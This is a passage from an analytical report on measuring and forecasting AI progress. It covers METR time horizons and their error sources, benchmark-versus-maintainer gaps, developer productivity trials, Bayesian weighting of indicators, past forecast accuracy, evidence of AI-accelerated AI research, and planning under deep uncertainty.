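Direct measures of technical progress do not rely on price indices, but they have their own errors. METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. That interval spans 3.5 doublings, or 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

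METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping, which treats its tasks as a sample from all the tasks it might have used. It draws families of similar tasks at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then redraws the tasks within each family and the model's attempts at each task, fits a new success curve and calculates the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Because the choice of tasks affects every model, comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than one would infer from their separate intervals.

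The intervals widen as a test approaches saturation, the point at which it is so easy that it no longer distinguishes between strong systems. A model that fails only a few tasks provides little evidence about the task length at which its success rate drops to half. The longer tasks that METR (2026) added in January cut the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had solved many of the hardest tasks, so its interval was very wide again. In May METR warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its estimates, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. None of those tasks was longer than 30 hours.

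Near the top of the range, the assumed shape of the success curve matters as much as the data. Alexander Barry of METR changed the results for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failure on an easy task, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

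Barry's estimates of the main sources of error appear below. The last column converts them into time at a four-month doubling time.

| Source of error | Effect on the newest models' horizons, as of March 2026 | Effect on a forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the set happens to contain | Often a factor of two either way | 4 months either way |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2.5 months later |
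| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually little change for others | 3 months later |
| Noise in the recorded task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0 to 60% | 2 months later, possibly 0 to 5 |

The bootstrapped interval covers only the first row. The other effects overlap, so one can't add them up. But most reasonable changes to the method lower the newest models' horizons, so a forecaster should not assume that the effects cancel out.

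The result for public tasks raised the possibility that Opus 4.6 had seen some of the answers in training. METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on them. Almost all the difference came from a few machine-learning research problems, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at. Barry concludes that a handful of tasks can change the estimate substantially.

METR uses task length to predict success, so noise in the lengths is error in an explanatory variable. Barry finds that 80 percent of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The noise flattens the success curve, which makes the horizon at 80 percent success look too short. It also means the longest recorded times are probably overestimates, so a strong model gets credit for solving harder problems than it did.

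Nobody can remove this noise, so Barry estimated its effect by adding more. He made the recorded task lengths progressively noisier, measured how the estimated horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This method, called SIMEX, produced the estimate of 30 percent, though Barry puts little trust in the exact figure. A cruder correction, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15 percent.

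### The long-run slope and the recent one

Kwa defends the long-run trend by arguing that it doesn't depend on a precise horizon for any single model. For example, it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes some 74 months later. A line through those two models alone gives a doubling time of 5.4 months if GPT-2's horizon was half a second and 6.7 months if it was three seconds. The sixfold uncertainty changes the slope by about a fifth because the horizon grew several thousandfold between the two models.

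For the same reason, several disputed choices of method would shift every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged, if they affect all task lengths in the same proportion. METR uses the geometric mean of people's times, for example, and an ordinary average would make the times about 25 percent longer. METR could also have timed the best engineers, who would finish sooner than the people it hired.

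Kwa is less sure about the acceleration in 2025. METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out to him that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, only estimates. If METR overestimated those lengths, progress would seem to speed up just as models became able to do such tasks. A software mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had also exaggerated recent growth. The software had been penalising steep success curves, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent but changed earlier ones less.

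In April the newsletter Understanding AI judged that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact. METR's November update used much longer tasks, and some capabilities still appeared to be improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. Saturation is therefore unlikely to explain all the recent growth. But timing people on very long tasks is expensive, so a task set that avoids saturation may have to rely more on estimates of how long the tasks take people.

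Although the long-run slope is well measured, recent progress has been faster than it implies, and the more relevant recent slope is less certain.

### Passing the test and doing the job

A longer or cleaner set of tasks would not show whether the tasks resemble real work. METR (2026) examined this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The benchmark counts a solution as correct if it passes automated tests. METR asked four maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 solutions by AI models and decide whether they would accept each one into the project. The maintainers were not told which solutions were by AI.

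Human reviewers are inconsistent too, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 solutions that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its solutions accepted would score 50. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half the AI solutions that passed the tests. Scores based on their decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark's scores.

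Whether that gap is growing matters for a forecast. Scores based on maintainers' decisions rose by 9.6 points a year less than the automated scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that the benchmark overstated the rate of progress, though it provides good evidence that the benchmark overstated usefulness.

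The newest model it tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would revise the work after criticism. Counting only acceptances also misses some improvement. Claude 4 Opus had barely more solutions accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its rejected solutions passed the tests and failed only because the code was badly written.

Tests can also wrongly reject good work. OpenAI warns that some are too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. METR looked for this error in a small sample and found it on one problem out of 27.

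The newest models still have a gap of this kind. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's actual work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

The kind of work matters even more. Kwa reports that time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. This gap equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so visual work lags software by about two years if both horizons double every four months, and by three to four years if they double every seven. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields, which gives some support to treating the ratio as constant.

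A task's length may also be a poor measure of difficulty for some work. OpenAI compared models on freelance programming jobs and found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success, though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

### A scale without equal steps

Even an exact time horizon would not show how much more capable one model is than another. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30, but no measure of AI capability is known to have equal intervals like this. A pupil who answers six questions out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who answers four, but it would be odd to call the first pupil 50 percent better.

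It is unclear how gains in the time horizon translate into gains in capability, even though hours look like a more solid unit than test scores. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two releases would be larger than all the progress in computing and AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 of the roughly 14 doublings since GPT-2. That seems more sensible, but the data don't establish that every doubling is an equal gain in capability. Kwa himself cautions that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work one can automate.

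The Epoch Capabilities Index does not solve the problem, because its intervals come from the S-shaped formula that converts ability into scores, and another formula might fit the same scores about as well while spacing the models differently. Whether progress is accelerating can therefore depend on the scale. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 accelerates, but the logarithms of those numbers rise by equal steps.

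Changes in the tests could also produce an apparent acceleration. A benchmark that separates models sharply turns a small gain in ability into a large gain in score. Researchers introduced many harder tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning at about the time reasoning models appeared. METR's set combines very short tasks with longer, multi-step ones, and models moved from the short tasks to the long ones in the same period. Part of the speed-up that Epoch AI found in both measures could therefore have come from the tests, which would make the agreement between the measures weaker evidence of a real acceleration.

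The argument rules out statements such as "twice as capable", but many forecasts don't need them. Changing the scale does not change the order of the models or the date on which a model reaches a given score, so a forecaster can still ask when AI will complete half the month-long tasks in a specified set. Extrapolation requires only a scale on which the past trend has been regular. Forecasters can use hindcasting to learn which scales have predicted well, but not to learn what a model with a one-month horizon would do to an economy.

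### Asking developers and timing them

One way around the problem of scale is to measure how AI affects people's work. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they meant to do, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, points out that the developers nevertheless believed AI was speeding them up. A forecaster who relied on their impressions would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

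The result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial that August, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the original developers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The estimate for the new developers is 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

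METR does not trust these figures, because AI had become too popular for the trial to work. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without it, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

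A trial could miss much of the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 5 hours without AI and 4.5 with it, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 65 hours to 42.5, a saving of 35 percent. If the developer withholds the long task from the trial, the measured saving is 10 percent.

Timing had also become unreliable, because developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Some also left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. The bias would also grow as AI improved, because more people would refuse to work without it, so repeating the same trial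 every year could make a rising benefit look flat.

Surveys do not need a comparison group working without AI, and METR (2026) considers them a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. They are cheap and can cover questions that no experiment could, but people find it hard to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more promising design, in which participants couldn't hold back tasks and didn't have to give up AI. METR randomly assigned each person to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave everyone the same task, speeding up a program that trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two models, so it doesn't measure the total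 benefit of AI.

### Reporting the error

A forecaster can make these problems visible with a short procedure:

1. Name both the measure and the target, and say how they differ.
2. Give a range for random error, and state which sources of error it covers.
3. Convert each suspected constant error into time by multiplying the doubling time by log₂ of the error factor.
4. Check whether the newest readings have larger errors than the old ones. If they do, give the forecast with and without them.
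5. Repeat the forecast with other defensible samples, spacings and curves, and report how far the date moves.
6. List the errors that none of these steps can detect.

Suppose the best model has a measured horizon of 24 hours, the doubling time is four months, and the target is a working month of 167 hours. The simple forecast is that models will reach the target in 11 months. If noise in the task lengths has inflated the measured horizon, and the true value is 30 percent lower, the forecast becomes 13 months. If the choice of tasks could also make the horizon wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the range around that forecast is 9 to 17 months. With a doubling time of five months instead of four, the central forecast would be 17 months. All these forecasts are for software tasks that a computer can check. For visual computer work with a horizon 40 times shorter, the corrected forecast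 would be nearly three years, provided that the gap stays constant.

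## Weighing indicators that disagree

American growth and productivity still looked ordinary on the Transformation Tracker in July 2026, while progress on most measures of AI capability had sped up. Both readings can be accurate. To combine them into one probability, a forecaster has to estimate how likely each reading would be if a transformation were under way and if it were not.

### Combining a quiet economy with fast technical progress

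Bayes' rule is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability of the hypothesis.

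Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster initially gives a 10 percent probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the hypothesis that AI began adding one percentage point to yearly productivity growth two years ago. Productivity data since then look ordinary. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would detect such a gain after two years only about 15 percent of the time. Ordinary data therefore had a probability of 85 percent if the hypothesis is true and 95 percent if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 0.895.

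Meanwhile a measure of AI capability has accelerated. The forecaster thinks this had a probability of 60 percent if the hypothesis is true and 20 percent if it is false, a ratio of 3. The new odds are

(1 ÷ 9) × 0.895 × 3 = 0.298

and the probability is 0.298 ÷ 1.298, or 23 percent.

The lack of visible change in the economic statistics hardly matters here because two years of data are a weak test of a one-point gain, though they are a much better test of a larger one. The table keeps the starting probability at 10 percent and the capability ratio at 3, and varies only the size and age of the supposed gain.

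| Supposed gain in yearly growth | Ratio for ordinary data, after 2 years | Combined probability | Ratio for ordinary data, after 5 years | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.89 | 23% | 0.72 | 19% |
| 2 points | 0.56 | 16% | 0.16 | 5% |
| 3 points | 0.20 | 6% | 0.006 | 0.2% |

If the hypothesis is that growth will accelerate next year, ordinary data so far are about equally likely whether or not it is true, so the probability stays at about 25 percent. Two people who disagree about whether the quiet economy is reassuring may therefore have different hypotheses in mind.

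### When two indicators are really one

Suppose the forecaster finds a second benchmark that has also accelerated, and multiplies the odds by another 3. The probability rises from 23 to 47 percent. If the second benchmark just repeats the first, because it uses the same test results or nearly the same tasks, that increase is unjustified. The correct ratio for the second reading is its probability *given the first reading* if the hypothesis is true, divided by that same probability if the hypothesis is false. A pure repeat is certain in both cases, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 23 percent.

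Most pairs of indicators overlap only partly. If *n* indicators are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. An error here is any movement that has nothing to do with the hypothesis. Three benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.15 independent benchmarks. If each has a ratio of 3, their combined ratio is about 3^1.15, or 3.5, rather than 27. In the example, that is the difference between 26 and 73 percent. (The formula assumes errors with a normal distribution, so it is only a guide.)

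When two indicators move together, the problem is any shared cause other than the truth of the hypothesis. A forecaster can look for such causes by tracing each series back to its raw data and asking what else could have moved both. For instance, heavy training on programming raises scores on every benchmark that contains programming. The forecaster can also check whether the series have tended to depart from their trends at the same times.

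*METR Time Horizons* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as a sanity check on METR's trend and finds a similar acceleration. The check adds some evidence because the index covers more than coding. But both series track the same models from the same few companies, so it adds much less than an independent measurement would.

Shared data can also create a false disagreement. In the spring of 2026, Todd compared two readings of Mythos, a new Anthropic model. It seemed to be on trend by ECI, but Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. A reader pointed out that both charts used Anthropic's data. Somebody had converted the company's scores to the ECI scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. The indexes had not disagreed, and the difference came at least partly from which earlier models the charts included.

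How a forecaster groups the evidence also affects the result. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a scenario of very rapid AI progress that they had helped to write. When they averaged by category, progress had run at 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace. When they averaged over individual predictions, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84. They prefer the lower figures. One advantage of averaging by category is that it keeps five similar predictions from counting five times. In July, however, a preliminary update raised their overall estimate from 65 to about 75 percent.

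### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

A method's past record can also help decide how much weight it deserves. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the events these leaders predicted within six months to take six to 18 months instead would have done quite well.

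| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
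| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most on the first two questions and was still far off. On the last question, Todd had given a 7 percent chance by December 2027. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts were within the stated range, and the other two were much too slow.

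Todd gives two main reasons for forecasting too little progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often split the difference between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Todd also misread low scores. A test score that rises from 2 to 4 percent has doubled, as has one that rises from 10 to 20, and on an exponential trend it is the doubling that matters. But it is easy to see the first rise as a gain of two points and expect only two more.

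The record is informal, and Todd both chose the questions and was one of the forecasters. Several of the misses share a cause, because the same advances in reasoning raised scores in both mathematics and programming, so the table contains fewer than six independent failures. It is still good evidence that forecasters gave too little weight to a recent acceleration. But a slowdown in 2027 would reverse the ranking of the groups, and the company leaders' accuracy is evidence of good judgment only if their forecasts reflected more than an interest in sounding optimistic.

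The scoring also doesn't show that direct indicators are better than indirect ones. Revenue is an indirect indicator, and forecasters underestimated it as well. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Forecasters who had assumed that a large advance in mathematics would soon show up in national accounts would have done worse than those who forecast the two separately.

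Direct measures can also mislead when read too literally. Cotra notes that by February 2026 AI agents had done some very well-specified jobs that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler. Their work was imperfect, but better than one would have guessed from their measured time horizons.

### Dates from computing power and the brain

Cotra had earlier produced one of the most influential forecasts of transformative AI, in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, using comparisons with biology that she called biological anchors, and when somebody could afford that much. She had no measure of AI ability from which to extrapolate.

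One anchor is the computation a person's brain performs while growing up. Cotra put the brain at about 10^15 operations a second, so thirty years of learning, or about 10^9 seconds, takes around 10^24 operations. Another anchor is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past, about 10^41 operations. Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these two, which assume a neural network that runs on roughly as much computation as a brain and estimate the amount of training it needs from past machine learning results. Cotra then projected how fast developers would increase their spending, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount required. The resulting median date was around 2050.

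A 2026 retrospective upheld the main premise of Cotra's forecast, that more computation would produce much more capable AI, but found that a bad estimate of algorithmic progress was enough alone to make the forecast date wrong. Cotra had assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

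A simplified version of the method shows how much this matters. Suppose that in 2020 the largest training run was 35 doublings short of the requirement. If spending doubles every two years, the price of computation halves every two and a half, and algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half, the gap shrinks by 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4, or 1.3, doublings a year and closes after 27 years, in 2047. If algorithms instead halve the requirement every eight months and the other two rates stay the same, algorithms contribute 1.5 doublings a year, the total rises to 2.4, and the gap closes in about 2035.

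By 2022 Cotra had moved the median to about 2040. Some readers of the retrospective suspect that social pressure had made the first estimate too late. Others had long suspected that forecasters predict AI too early because they want to see it within their own lifetimes, and both suspicions are hard to test.

In this case computing power, an indirect indicator, gave the right direction but a poor date. Forecasting from inputs requires a separate estimate for every step between the input and the result, and a bad estimate for the least understood step can make the whole forecast wrong. A direct trend such as METR's avoids this problem because its slope already includes the effects of better algorithms, bigger budgets and anything else that helped. However, one can't tell from the slope alone what would happen if one of those contributions ran out. Transformative AI, by a definition based on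 economic growth, hasn't arrived, so one can score Cotra's parameters but not yet the date.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A further dispute now centres on better algorithms, because AI may be helping to find them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this question, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. METR staff, equivalent to two and a half people working full-time, spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

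METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of ECI, the index that had caused confusion in the discussion of Mythos. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

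When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Faster progress doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

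Other estimates start from the researchers' productivity. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive (geometric mean). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had similarly criticized an earlier survey at Anthropic for its small sample, coarse answers and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks Mythos actually made staff about 1.6 times as productive.

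Kwa tries to infer the gain from code instead. Anthropic had reported producing about eight times as much code as before. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and other work can partly substitute for it, a standard economic model gives a gain of 8^0.5, or 2.8. Sensible researchers would not produce eight times as much code if the other half of their work were a strict bottleneck, because research could then at most double and they would have no use for more than twice the code. A reader made the good reply that programmers may now test many more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree with the conclusion.

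Research needs computing power as well as labour, so a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up progress by a smaller factor. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity would speed up progress 1.2-fold, which is the labour gain raised to the power of 0.39. Applying the same exponent to the other estimates gives a rough illustration of the speed-up they imply.

| Basis of the estimate | Gain in researchers' productivity | Implied speed of AI progress |
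|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's judgment | 1.6-fold | 1.2 times as fast |
| Kwa's model of code output | 2.8-fold | 1.5 times as fast |
| Survey of Anthropic's staff | 4-fold | 1.7 times as fast |

The same conversion can be applied to METR's figures. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast, which implies researchers about four times as productive. The estimates are therefore closer than "1.6" and "4" make them appear. This does not vindicate the survey, because METR made its assessment months later, after better models had arrived.

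### What Google DeepMind measured

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It found that AI was automating some components while humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

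This could be a real difference between the companies, as Anthropic may use AI better in its research or have started earlier. The two studies also used different indexes, and METR's range shows that one defensible analysis of Anthropic's data yields a speedup of only 10%, which many people would describe as no significant acceleration. Comparing model scores can't settle the question, because Google had been behind and could have caught up through either years of steady progress or a sudden burst. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Argon at 166 on ECI, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and closer to the best models than any Gemini had been since February.

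On 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His statement may reverse the October finding, since the company could have learned more in the weeks after its report, but the two could also be consistent.

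Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's index rises by 15 points a year, of which AI's help contributes 3. The next year AI contributes 6 points, but the gains from human ideas and extra computing fall from 12 to 9. AI now accounts for 40 percent of the gain, but the total is still 15 points. A forecaster who hears that AI is a major factor therefore still needs to know what would have happened without it and whether the total has changed. Kavukcuoglu also linked AI's help to more frequent releases, but a lab can release models more often without improving them any faster over the year.

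OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) separates these questions more clearly. It tracks inputs (such as the use of AI agents and how researchers divide their time), the research process, and outputs. The outputs include lines of code and numbers of experiments as well as OpenAI's own ECI. Code and experiments could multiply without any change in how fast the models improve.

### Forecasting from a redacted report

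METR saw evidence that the public cannot see. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and METR writes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers. Google assessed its own research speed, so outsiders have to rely on the company's judgment.

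Outsiders reading a redacted report have to judge the evaluator, because they cannot see all the evidence. Suppose two readers both start with a 30 percent probability that research at Anthropic has sped up greatly. The first thinks METR would reach its verdict 80 percent of the time if this were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. The verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises that reader's probability to 63 percent. The second thinks the figures are 70 and 35 percent, which gives a ratio of 2 and a probability of 46 percent. Without the redacted data, they can argue only about how reliable METR's verdict is. METR also warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

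There are reasons to trust METR as an evaluator. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though it accepts free access and usage. METR also disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer received from Anthropic during talks with the company, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. But Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided computing between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

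Redaction also makes double counting harder to avoid. METR's verdict rests partly on the published growth in Anthropic's index. An outsider who updates on the verdict and then again on the figure of 1.9 counts the index twice, and can't work out how much of the verdict came from the redacted evidence.

Small differences in wording can matter when the figures are missing. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A reader could reasonably have assumed a factor of 1.3 or 1.5. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated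 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### When to trust aggregates and when to trust direct measures

The best reason to trust aggregates is that they include bottlenecks nobody has thought to list. If AI makes half of a job eight times as fast and doesn't change the other half, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8)). A benchmark for the first half would show an eightfold gain. Aggregates also reflect whether anyone can use the result. When METR (2025) gave an AI agent real tasks from its trial with software developers, the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Similarly, Todd likes revenue best of all the indicators because it is the hardest to game, since customers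 have to pay.

The growth of total revenue can speed up even when no company's growth does. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and a total's growth rate moves towards that of its fastest-growing part. If one company with 90 percent of revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and another with 10 percent grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. The price of renting AI chips, which had usually fallen by about 30 percent a year, rose by 30 percent in four months. That supports the view that demand was surging, but it isn't independent of the revenue evidence, because customers' demand for AI drives both.

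Aggregate economic statistics deserve the most weight when the question is how much AI has changed the economy and enough time has passed for any change to appear in the data. They are poor evidence about a change that is small, recent or still to come, and they are no use as a warning if something irreversible happens before the change appears in them.

Direct measures change before economic statistics do because a model has to be able to do a job before anyone can rely on it. In August 2026, OpenAI's new mathematical results were a better warning of what followed than counts of published papers. Direct measures deserve the most weight when an event depends on ability and requires few people to adopt the technology, as when a model finds flaws in widely used software. They also need a check against real work, or at least a stable relationship with it.

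AI research falls between these cases. A developer can use its own model at once, so the adoption lag that delayed the gains from electric motors may be very short. But experiments still need computing power, which a benchmark of coding skill doesn't measure. The speed at which a lab's models improve does reflect that constraint, so the index METR used is both a direct measure of capability and an aggregate measure of research. No single index does both for the wider economy, and research speed inside one company could stay doubled for years before the effect appeared in productivity statistics.

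## Planning when the forecast stays uncertain

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI before the indicators agree. They can still make good decisions if they know how harmful each kind of mistake would be and which observations would change their minds.

### Why the median is the wrong date

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a government thinks a dangerous kind of AI is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2035 or 2050. The government loses one unit for each year its defences are ready before the AI arrives, and ten units for each year it lacks defences afterwards.

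| Defences ready in | Cost if danger arrives in 2028 | In 2035 | In 2050 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0 | 7 | 22 | 9.7 |
| 2035 | 70 | 0 | 15 | 28.3 |
| 2050 | 220 | 150 | 0 | 123.3 |

The median date is 2035, but planning for that date costs about three times as much on average as being ready in 2028. Planning for the median would be the best choice if being ready a year late cost the same as being ready a year early.

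The same reasoning gives a general rule. Postponing readiness by a year saves a year's upkeep, *E*, if the danger hasn't arrived, and adds a year's damage, *L*, if it has. The two balance at the date by which the danger has a probability of

E ÷ (E + L)

of having arrived. If the two costs are equal, this is 50 percent, the median. If lateness costs ten times as much, it is 9 percent, and if it costs a hundred times as much, 1 percent. The right date therefore depends on the early end of the forecast, which is usually the part that forecasters know least about. If the damage is irreversible, the rule is too lenient, because being a month late could cost as much as being ten years late. Early preparation has its own risk, since the defences may turn out to suit the wrong technology.

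The range of dates for AI really is this wide. The timelines model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded, estimates when an "automated coder" could replace a developer's entire programming staff. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that this date can move between 2028 and 2050 depending on a single parameter, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. In the earlier illustration, which began with a four-month doubling, ten doublings took 26 months if each was 10 percent quicker than the last, but they would take 64 months if each were 10 percent slower. Kwa adds that there is little data for estimating this parameter.

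Forecasters who disagree have no good way to settle on probabilities for the three dates in the table, so the averages in its last column lose their meaning. Planners call this deep uncertainty, which means that experts cannot agree on the model or the probabilities that should guide a decision.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set out one method for such cases in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners usually agree on a forecast first and then choose the best plan for it. In robust decision making they start with some plans and look for the futures in which each would fail:

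1. List the goals, the possible actions and the uncertain quantities, and build a model that connects them.
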